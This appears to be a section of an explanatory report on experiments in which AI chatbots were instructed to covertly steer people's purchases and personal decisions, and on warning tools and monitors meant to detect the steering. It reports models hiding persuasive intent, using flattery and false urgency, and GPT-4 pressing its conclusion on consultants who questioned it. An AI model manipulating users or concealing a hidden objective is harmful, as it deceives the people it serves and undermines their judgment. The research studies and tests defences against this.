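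After the shopping task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of all the books that had come up in their session and marked the ones they thought the system favoured.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Named books that were sponsored, among people who reported bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
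| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |

Moving from a search page to a neutral chatbot made no detectable difference to what people chose. People chose sponsored books much more often when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Even when it was also told to hide its intent, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, about 14 percentage points more than with the neutral chatbot.

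The researchers' stricter measure, detection accuracy, is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored. A person who reported no bias scores zero, and someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%. The 17.9% for active persuasion is therefore an average score, which is close to the share of people who spotted the promoted books but not identical, because partly correct answers also count toward it.

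The scores are low mainly because few people reported bias at all. Those who reported it under active persuasion were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured. The researchers had asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed one ordinary way of discovering that a description was exaggerated. But all of the participants had agreed to take part in research that might involve deception, so they may have been more suspicious than most shoppers.

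### How many of them really noticed?

About one in ten people in the two groups without active persuasion reported bias. This is the experiment's closest measure of a false alarm rate, but it is imperfect because the sponsored books came first. In the search group, 24.4% of the books that people named were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In the neutral chatbot group, the share was 37.6%, so a few people may have noticed the order, but most of the books named were not sponsored.

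With a false alarm rate of 10.7%, the formula suggests that about 13% of people really noticed active persuasion and about 4% noticed concealed persuasion. Answers to the yes-or-no question didn't distinguish the concealed group from the neutral one, so someone who looked only at those answers might conclude that concealment had kept people from noticing the steering.

The naming question shows more real noticing. Detection accuracy was 9.5% with concealed persuasion and 3.6% with the neutral chatbot, a gap too large to be chance. Suppose that people who really noticed named only sponsored books, and that the others who reported bias were no more accurate than people with the neutral chatbot. Then about two thirds of the reports under active persuasion were real, and about half of those under concealed persuasion. On that assumption, about 15% of all participants noticed active persuasion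 and 7% noticed concealed persuasion. These are rough estimates, but both methods put real noticing well below the raw detection rates of 22.3% and 14.6%.

### People who saw the label and reported no bias

The labelled group helps check what the bias question measures. The researchers had warned these participants and marked the sponsored books on the screen, yet about 60% of them said they noticed no bias. Some may have ignored the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that others saw a label but didn't connect it to how the chatbot talked about the book.

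A shopper can know that a seller paid for a book's placement and still take the chatbot's enthusiasm as an honest opinion. Or she might recognise the enthusiasm as advertising but not call it "bias", since online shops promote products all the time. If so, the bias question misses some people who noticed the promotion, possibly in the other groups too.

The labels didn't clearly protect people either. In the labelled group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% under active persuasion. After adjusting for multiple comparisons, the researchers estimated that the effect could be anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

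Salvi and colleagues also tested whether learning the truth changed how much people valued their choice. They offered participants a dollar in place of their book, both before and after explaining the experiment and identifying the sponsored books. Of those who kept their book the first time, 26 of 152 in the active persuasion group took the dollar the second time, compared with 10 of 133 in the search group. In the labelled group, 23 of 155 did, even though they had seen the labels all along, so the explanation apparently told them something the labels had not. But most people in every group who had wanted their book still wanted it. Failing to notice the steering therefore did not necessarily harm them much, though a manager who learned that the summary had left out a failed audit would probably feel differently.

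### Counting people who were moved without noticing

Like Anthropic's group totals, the published rates for choosing and noticing are separate, so they give only a range for how many people chose a sponsored book without noticing the push. At the rates in the experiment, 407 of every 1,000 shoppers with the concealed chatbot would choose a sponsored book and 146 would report bias. The number who chose a sponsored book without reporting bias would be between 261, if all 146 are among the 407, and 407, if none of them are.

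The range is therefore 26.1% to 40.7% with concealment, and the same calculation gives 38.9% to 61.2% for active persuasion. Salvi and colleagues recorded each participant's choice and whether they reported noticing the steering, so a table combining the two would replace each range with a single number.

These ranges include people who would have chosen a sponsored book without any persuasion, as 26.8% did with the neutral chatbot. Subtracting that share leaves 34.4% of participants who were swayed by active persuasion and 13.9% who were swayed by concealed persuasion. This assumes that persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book they would otherwise have chosen. Some or all of the people who were swayed may be among those who reported bias.

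| Share of participants | Active persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose a sponsored book | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Reported bias | 22.3% | 14.6% |
| Chose a sponsored book and reported no bias | 38.9–61.2% | 26.1–40.7% |
| Chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion | 34.4% | 13.9% |
| Chose it because of the persuasion and reported no bias | 12.1–34.4% | 0–13.9% |

It is possible but unlikely that concealed persuasion moved no one without their noticing. Nearly every report of bias in that group would have to come from someone the chatbot had moved, yet about one in ten people report bias even when the chatbot is neutral. The naming answers suggest that only about 7% of participants really noticed the concealed persuasion and 15% the active persuasion. If so, at least 7% were moved without noticing under concealed persuasion and at least 19% under active persuasion.

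The version that wasn't told to be subtle probably steered more people without their noticing than the version told to hide its steering. Concealment reduced the number of people who noticed, but it caused a much larger drop in the number who were steered. A company that cared only about sales would therefore have little reason to conceal the steering, but one that feared complaints might, since the damage from a few angry customers can outweigh the benefit of many satisfied ones.

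### Buying a fitness tracker, making up with a friend

The other experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used personal decisions and much longer conversations. Its 233 participants, who spoke Chinese or English, each worked through three fictional situations. About half had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others had to decide how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

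Participants rated their options from 1 to 10 before and after exchanging at least ten rounds of messages with an AI agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's answers to a short personality test. One agent was neutral and two were manipulative. Both manipulative agents had a hidden objective to promote a particular harmful option, and one also had a list of established manipulation tactics, including flattery and false urgency.

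The researchers read participants' answers to open questions about the agent and counted those that described it as helpful and those that mentioned signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive. They never asked directly about manipulation. The table combines these counts with the changes in participants' top-rated options. A harmful shift could be a move away from the best option or from one harmful option to another.

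| Domain and outcome | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: shifted toward the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Financial: mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
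| Emotional: shifted toward the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: found the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

Of the two published figures for harmful shifts with the neutral financial agent, 28.3% is probably correct, because the shares for all outcomes, including no change, add up to 100% only with that figure. Using it, the steering effect is about 33 percentage points.

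Only one of the 79 people with a neutral agent mentioned signs of influence without being asked. In the bookshop experiment, where the researchers asked directly, about one in ten people with the neutral chatbot reported bias. The experiments differ in too many ways to compare reliably, but we would expect this gap if asking directly makes some people suspicious. The low rate of false alarms among unprompted comments makes those comments more believable, but we can't tell from it how many people had doubts and didn't mention them.

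People can find an agent helpful and still suspect its motives. Of the 38 people who discussed financial decisions with the agent that had tactics, 30 found it helpful and 11 mentioned signs of influence, so at least three did both. The researchers nevertheless treat the high helpfulness figures as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation.

The same reasoning as for the bookshop gives a minimum for unnoticed steering. Each person made three decisions, so the 13.2% of people who mentioned influence from the simpler financial agent made 13.2% of the decisions. Even if all of those were harmful shifts, another 48% of all decisions were harmful shifts by people who mentioned no influence. Since 28.3% of decisions shifted with the neutral agent, the hidden objective probably changed at least 20% of decisions without the participant mentioning influence. For the agent with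 tactics, the minimum is only about 2%, because more people mentioned influence while the effect on decisions was about the same.

People mentioned influence less often after emotional conversations than after financial ones, although the harmful shifts were still large. The researchers suggest that the steering was more covert in the emotional conversations. It may also be harder to recognise steering in advice to vent about a friend than in a recommendation for a tracker that exceeds your budget. The comparison is based on few comments, since each group had only 37 to 41 people. Among those with manipulative agents, seven people mentioned influence in the emotional scenarios and sixteen did in the financial ones.

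The study offers little help in predicting who is easiest to steer. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts in financial decisions, and people with a stronger sense of obligation to return favours made fewer in emotional ones. But the researchers tested more than two dozen characteristics in each domain, so chance alone would usually produce about one such result in each, which is what they found.

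### Does subtlety cost influence?

In Anthropic's 2024 results, the only model shown to change people's decisions also raised suspicion. This might suggest that a model can't influence people without being noticed.

The bookshop results support a weaker version of that idea. Instructing the chatbot to hide its aim cut the share of people choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 40.7%, which removed about 60% of the steering effect measured against the neutral chatbot. Some of the gap could come from differences between the participants, because the researchers ran the active version in January and the concealed one in February. But the concealed version was also about 15 points less effective than the labelled version, which ran at the same time and displayed its aim on the screen.

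The transcripts suggest why the concealed version was less successful. Under active persuasion, the chatbots praised sponsored books extravagantly, linked them to the reader's tastes and wrote far more about them. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot ran down the alternatives in these ways. The concealed version treated the books more evenly, partly because its instructions called for that, and so made less use of the tactics associated with success. Differences in tactics statistically accounted for a little over half of the gap between the two versions. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so some other feature of the conversations could explain part of the link.

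The concealed version still moved about 14% of people. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on such a difference would be about 18 percentage points, so an experiment of that size would usually fail to detect it. Anthropic's small experiment could have missed a similar effect from its subtler models.

The tasks could also explain the difference. There is no correct choice of novel, so a slightly warmer description may be enough to sway a reader. Anthropic's participants were looking for a correct business decision and could check the model's work. Evidence against a bad option gives people a reason to resist, and a subtle model may be unable to overcome it without pushing harder, though a model that leaves out the evidence may not need to push.

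The results for financial and emotional decisions don't fit a simple trade-off between subtlety and effectiveness either. Adding manipulation tactics to the agent's hidden objective did not produce more harmful shifts. In the financial scenarios, the tactics may have made the agent more conspicuous. There, 11 of 38 people mentioned signs of influence, compared with 5 of 38 for the simpler agent, though chance could explain the difference. If the difference is real, the simpler agent was less obvious without being less effective. The study didn't include an agent instructed to be subtle, so it can't show whether such instructions would reduce an agent's influence.

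Concealment may also weaken persuasion more in some models than in others. In the bookshop, it lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by about 12 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro and 36 with DeepSeek v3.2. These estimates are very uncertain because each group had only about 80 people per model, and the researchers found no significant differences between models within either group. The estimates still suggest that some models may be better than others at combining persuasion with concealment, so a developer could not safely assume that concealment would weaken its own model's persuasion by the average amount.

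## Do warnings and checking tools protect people?

Few people in the bookshop experiment noticed on their own that the chatbot was steering them, so researchers have built tools that point it out. If one of these tools displayed a warning next to the purchasing manager's summary, she might become suspicious but still buy from supplier B. She might open the file, find the failed audit and buy from supplier A. Or she might stop trusting chatbots altogether and later ignore an honest summary that would have helped her avoid a bad supplier.

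A warning can therefore raise suspicion, improve the decision or reduce trust in all advice, and it may do several of these at once. If researchers test it only on people with a steered model, they can't tell a useful warning from one that makes people reject whatever a chatbot recommends. A fair test also needs people with an honest model. Here are some invented results for managers choosing between A and B:

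| | Chose correctly with a steered model | Chose correctly with an honest model |
|---|---:|---:|
| No warning | 55% | 80% |
| Warning | 70% | 75% |

The left-hand column shows that the warning raises the result by 15 percentage points among managers with a steered model. It also lowers the result by 5 points among managers whose chatbot was honest, and a test without honest models would not detect this loss. If fewer than a quarter of managers had a steered model, showing everyone this warning would do more harm than good. A tool that gave no warning when the model was honest would avoid the loss, so its value depends heavily on how often it gives false alarms.

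Neither of the two main experiments on warnings included a group with an honest model.

### Tags that name the tactic

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, reports an experiment with 488 people in the US. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, for advice on one of eight everyday topics. The model had a harmful hidden objective adapted from Shen and colleagues' study. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it nudged them toward high-risk decisions. The researchers randomly gave 238 participants an interface called DISARM and the other 250 an ordinary chat window.

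After the model's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Small tags marked the replies that used one of 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. If participants clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ratings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the model's position without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, which the paper reports as a 78% reduction. The 12-point difference is more reliable than the percentage because some of the movement in both groups could have happened without any persuasion. Participants discussed statements they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again.

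Part of the benefit may also have come from the researchers' instruction to the model to back off when someone resisted, since anyone who objected because of a tag would then have faced less pressure. Participants who had just seen a chatbot labelled manipulative may have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds.

Even with the tags, most people did not become critical of the model. In the DISARM group, about 40% of messages contained no pushback, 28% disputed what the model had said, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People who went along with the model more often also moved further toward its position, though they may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

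After the conversation, participants rated the advice from 1 to 7. The researchers then revealed that they had told the model to manipulate people, explained its hidden aim, and asked participants to rate the advice again.

| Average rating of the advice | No tags, before reveal | No tags, after reveal | DISARM, before reveal | DISARM, after reveal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
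| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Would act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

After the reveal, people without tags changed their accuracy and bias ratings more than the DISARM group did, as one would expect if the reveal surprised them. But they were still slightly more willing to act on the advice than the DISARM group had been before the reveal. Learning about manipulation afterwards apparently reduces its influence less than seeing it marked at the time.

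The researchers also asked participants about AI assistants in general, before the conversation and after the reveal. Willingness to act on an assistant's advice without double-checking fell from 3.29 to 2.99 in the group without tags and from 3.47 to 3.07 in the DISARM group. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell clearly only in the DISARM group, from 4.61 to 4.18. By then, everyone knew that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, so these ratings don't isolate the tags' effect. They also don't measure whether someone with DISARM would turn down good advice from an honest chatbot.

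A real version of DISARM would have to detect the tactics itself, which is harder than what it did in the experiment. There, the model planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the tags came from that plan. The researchers also had people and a language model identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two of the researchers ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. The language model's agreement with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, so its labels were close to useless. The experiment therefore shows what tags might achieve if the tactics could be detected reliably.

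### A dog that barks at the chatbot

*AI Watchdog*, from August 2026, did use a working detector, a second model (Llama 3.3 70B) that monitored participants' conversations with GPT-4o. The 150 participants, all in the US, used GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and research a presentation on social media. The researchers scripted ten of GPT-4o's 28 turns to include a manipulative pattern, such as flattery, a claim to have human memories or a slanted comparison of two hotels. After each of these turns, participants chose whether to follow the suggestion.

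The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no protection. Two groups read a briefing on manipulative patterns beforehand, and one of these also drafted an example of a manipulative message. The other two had an animated dog beside the chat. When the monitor detected a pattern, the dog barked and displayed a prompt to reconsider the exchange. One group could dismiss the prompt, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

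| Protection | Manipulative messages that people flagged | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and drafting exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning had a statistically significant effect on choices. It lowered compliance by 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. It did not lead people to flag more messages or report more awareness of manipulation afterwards. Of all participants, 80% flagged no manipulative messages.

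The briefings may also have helped, but a reduction of about 12 points is hard to confirm with 30 people in a group. The researchers had expected the required reply to work best, because earlier studies found that making people stop and think reduced their reliance on AI. The required reply showed no detectable benefit, but the two kinds of warning didn't differ significantly from each other, so this isn't good evidence that asking for a reply does harm.

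Following a suggestion was not always a mistake. Someone who accepted a sensible idea after a compliment counted as having complied, and no group received the same ideas without the compliments. The hotel choice is easier to judge because the model promoted the hotel with the higher price and lower ratings. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning. The warning led people to a better decision on this choice, but it was only one of ten, and the groups were small.

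False alarms were common. With the dismissible warning, the monitor raised an alert on about four of the 18 turns that the researchers had scripted as neutral, and missed about one of the ten manipulative ones. Nearly a third of its alerts therefore came on turns scripted as neutral. Participants also made choices after some of these turns, but the paper doesn't report whether the alerts made them reject good suggestions. Data on those choices could partly make up for the lack of a comparison group that used an honest model.

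### Trust, and who watches the watchdog

In *AI Watchdog*, people who expressed more trust in AI followed more of the steered suggestions (correlation 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (correlation −0.33). Differences in trust account for about 5% of the variation in compliance and 11% of the variation in awareness. The paper describes trusting users as easier to manipulate and less aware of it, but the researchers measured trust after the tasks, and noticing manipulation may have lowered it. The result is a reason to test whether trusting people need more protection, but it doesn't establish that trust made them vulnerable.

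A monitor that sees every message could do harm, because whoever runs it could work out which users are easiest to steer. It also comments on a chatbot's replies while people are reading them, which the researchers call "a second layer of persuasion operating on the first". The dismissible warning changed choices without making people more aware of manipulation, and a company could use the same method to push people toward its own products. The researchers want independent audits of monitors, and want the software to run on the user's device so that no other company receives the conversations.

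An earlier experiment shows what a dishonest checking tool might do. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each one true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Its verdict was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT.

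A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, possibly because people had less room to move toward the truth, as in the quiz with Claude.

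The trivia items deserve less weight because one that the paper prints as an example has its answers reversed. The paper labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

Danry and colleagues also examined whether faulty logic made the explanations less convincing. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be true while the verdict is false. For example, "Supplier B is reliable because two customers were satisfied" is invalid because those customers may have been lucky. Participants believed false headlines less when the supporting explanation was invalid, but invalid arguments against true headlines had no statistically significant effect on belief.

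The paper cites this as a reason to teach people logic. But the researchers judged the validity of the explanations themselves and didn't ask participants whether they had noticed any flaws. The result shows that invalid explanations persuaded people less in one of two cases, but it doesn't show that spotting a flaw protects them. People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking weren't significantly better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of a false one. Newer models also make fewer obvious reasoning errors than GPT-3, so readers may now have fewer flaws to find.

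### Explanations that win agreement

Companies often present explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that people who can see an AI's reasons will reject bad ones. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real decisions at MIT Solve, an organisation that runs funding competitions for social ventures. In the study, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 submissions to a health equity competition. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation to pass or reject a submission, and some also saw a written rationale. The recommendations came from GPT-4, which had no hidden objective.

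Screeners followed GPT-4's recommendation 12 percentage points more often on matters of judgement when it came with a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria. The contrast fits the earlier finding that explanations reduce reliance on wrong answers when they make the answers easier to check. A screener can compare a factual claim with the application, but has nothing comparable to check when GPT-4 calls an idea unoriginal. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. GPT-4 produces the rationale by predicting text, just as it produces the recommendation, so the rationale is not a record of how it reached that recommendation.

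The later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that both groups with AI help made better decisions than people working alone, but that adding rationales to the AI's recommendations brought no further improvement. If the rationales made people agree more often but decide no better, they probably increased agreement with poor recommendations as well as good ones. The study also reports signs that rationales led screeners to reject more of the unconventional submissions with high potential.

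A small study of hospital rosters suggests one way explanations might fail to protect people. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked explanations, but the explanations didn't significantly change how often they accepted the AI's recommendations. Eye tracking showed that participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge.

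### What changed decisions

Of the warnings tested here, only AI Watchdog's dismissible one was shown to change people's choices, and it did so without measurably raising their awareness. DISARM reduced changes in belief and made people less willing to act on the advice, but participants had no decision to make. The bookshop's sponsorship labels came closest to changing awareness without changing choices. Disclosing the bank's interest had no detectable effect on choices.

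The more successful warnings were specific. DISARM identified a phrase and its possible purpose, and the dog barked at a particular message just before a choice. Neither the bank's disclosure nor the bookshop labels showed people which parts of the advice to distrust. Specificity may explain the difference, but no experiment has directly compared specific and general warnings.

Neither tool would help the purchasing manager much, however specific its warnings, because both look for manipulation only in what the chatbot writes. A monitor could find the missing audit only if it also read the supplier file, as the opposing adviser does in a debate.

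## How closely do the experiments resemble real decisions?

The purchasing manager has years of experience and colleagues to consult, and could lose their job over a mistake. Most participants in these experiments sat alone at a screen for a short session, on a topic they hadn't chosen, and a mistake had little consequence for them. Anthropic described the setting of its own 2024 test as artificial. Artificial conditions can make a model look more dangerous than it is, but some can also make it look safer.

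| In most experiments | In the manager's job | The experiments probably |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs pennies at most | A mistake costs the company money and may hurt her career | Overstate the danger somewhat |
| Paid online participants | An experienced buyer | Overstate it, but less than one might hope |
| An unfamiliar topic | A familiar trade, but an unread file | Overstate it only where knowledge exposes the error |
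| No outside sources | Former customers, public records, the internet | Overstate it if she uses them |
| One short session | Months of use | Could err either way |
| No colleagues | A second reviewer and written records | Overstate it if the reviewer reads the file |
| People know they are in a study | Nobody has told her to expect tricks | Could err either way |

These effects can't be added up because researchers have measured only some of them, mostly using advice that was wrong by accident or by design rather than advice from a model with a hidden objective.

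### Ten cents an answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get an answer from a language model called Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the model was nearly always wrong. If it had usually been right, accepting its answers would have been sensible, and fewer "I don't know" replies would not have been a concern.

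In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In three further experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by saying "I don't know". The last experiment had 853 participants and displayed the model's answer automatically, much as search engines now put an AI summary above the results. The table shows how participants answered, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

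| Last experiment | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Putting money at stake doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the model's advice, but they still got only about half as many right as people who didn't see it. Money had much less effect on their willingness to suspend judgment. Seeing the advice cut "I don't know" replies by about 33 percentage points without money at stake and by about 32 points with it. At these rates, someone who saw the advice would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, and someone who didn't would lose about 4 cents. Either could have avoided the loss by answering "I don't know" to every question.

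In the two earlier experiments with money, participants had to request the advice, and they requested it less often when they could lose money by being wrong. One of these experiments also measured confidence. Without money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 among people without AI and 76 among people who could consult it. With money at stake, the averages were 38 and 74.

The manager's equivalent of answering "I don't know" is to put off signing until someone has read the file. Higher stakes would probably make her more likely to do that, so low stakes probably do make the experiments overstate the danger. But 10 cents is far less than a supply contract is worth, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger sums or a threat to someone's reputation would reduce the gap further. They also used only one kind of question, with advice that was almost always wrong. People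 might decline to answer even less often with a model that is usually right, since they would have better reasons to trust it.

### People who do this for a living

Online participants are often paid a fixed amount per task, which rewards finishing quickly, and few know much about the subject. Professionals should be harder to mislead, and the evidence suggests that they are, but not by enough to make them safe.

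*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), comes closest to the manager's situation. In one part, 373 consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. Doing well could help their bonuses and promotion. Without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus a short course on how to instruct it. Chance could explain the gap between the two GPT-4 groups. BCG writes that the researchers expected GPT-4 to mislead anyone who relied on it completely, but nobody had told it to favour a brand.

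Some of the consultants questioned GPT-4's answers, as a careful manager would. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh, MIT Sloan School of Management) reports that researchers examined the conversations of 72 consultants who tried to validate its output. When a consultant first probed a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to add statistics in its favour. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion. After more questions, it combined claims about its own credibility with logical argument and attempts at rapport. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, the same number that had GPT-4 for the brand task. The 72 are probably those who tried to check it.

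This usefully describes what can happen when a person questions a model inside the same chat. It is weaker evidence that the tactics changed anyone's mind, since Walsh's account doesn't report how many of the 72 gave in. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to use every tactic, even if the pushback doesn't provoke them. The model also dates from April 2023. In a more recent trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found that a medical model called AMIE corrected itself when they asked about something it had made up. They caught most such errors and described many of them as mild.

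*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

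Physicians offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 points for the physicians' top choice of diagnosis. These averages include three cases in which both groups got the same sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the drop in scores on the other three was about twice the average, or 28 points for reasoning. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop among physicians who read the flawed advice may have been even larger.

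The trial shows that trained professionals sometimes accept wrong advice, which steering depends on, but it doesn't measure how far a model could steer them. Researchers inserted the errors, which served no aim, and the model had no reason to defend them or to hide the symptoms that contradicted them. A model with a hidden objective might be more effective because it could put its misleading claims where a physician is least likely to check. But it would also have to promote one particular conclusion, and recommending the same treatment for patient after patient might look odd.

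One experiment is a little closer to steering because the AI's errors followed a pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

People with more experience seem less likely to follow wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that a model's advice caused far fewer errors among radiology residents with more training, although only 20 residents took part. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more as the output gets harder to check.

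The manager's experience would therefore probably lead her to object if the summary claimed that a steel part could withstand twice the usual load, but it wouldn't help her notice that the summary left out supplier B's failed audit last spring. Experiments on unfamiliar topics overstate the danger of the false claim about steel, but probably not the danger of the omission.

### Sources that the adviser picks

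Many experiments give participants nothing to rely on except what the adviser tells them and what they already know. At work, the manager could call one of B's former customers or look up its safety record in a public register. The summary would then influence her much less, so experiments without outside sources probably overstate the danger. Outside sources help only if she checks them and they contain the information she needs.

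She may also mistake the model's own citations for independent sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians and CORA, a system that answers medical questions and links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician answered 16 questions, looked at CORA's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported CORA's answers, and could then change their own answers.

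With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But their ability to resist a wrong answer from CORA depended heavily on whether they thought its citations supported it. When a physician had started out right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only eight of the 23 cases where they thought at least one did.

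These numbers are small, and the physicians weren't randomly assigned convincing or unconvincing citations. Questions where a textbook seems to support a wrong answer may simply be harder. CORA's errors were also accidental. Still, a model with a hidden objective could choose citations that favour that objective, and the manager would see only those pages if she followed its links. A search engine would be a more independent check, unless she stopped at an AI summary at the top of the page. In the film experiments, people still adopted wrong answers they hadn't asked for.

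### One purchase or fifty

Over several months, the manager might learn to distrust a misleading chatbot, as quiz takers seem to have done with Claude within ten questions. Or the chatbot might earn her trust with months of good advice, then mislead her on one large contract.

Which of these happens depends largely on how often the model misleads her. Suppose she makes 50 purchases a year and checks a random tenth of them thoroughly enough to expose any steering. If the model misleads her on 25 purchases, she has about a 93% chance of catching it at least once. If it misleads her on one, she has a 10% chance, and less if she has stopped checking because the first 40 summaries were fine. She might notice later that B's deliveries are late, but that would look like bad luck with a supplier, and she couldn't see how A would have done.

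*Augmentation or erosion* describes the study that comes closest to testing what happens when people come to trust an AI that then gives wrong advice. In this study, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

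| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study doesn't show that the ten good suggestions caused this, because every radiologist saw them. A comparison group that saw a wrong suggestion first would have shown whether early trust made the difference. The radiologists also read only 50 mammograms, which gave them much less experience with the suggestions than months of daily use would.

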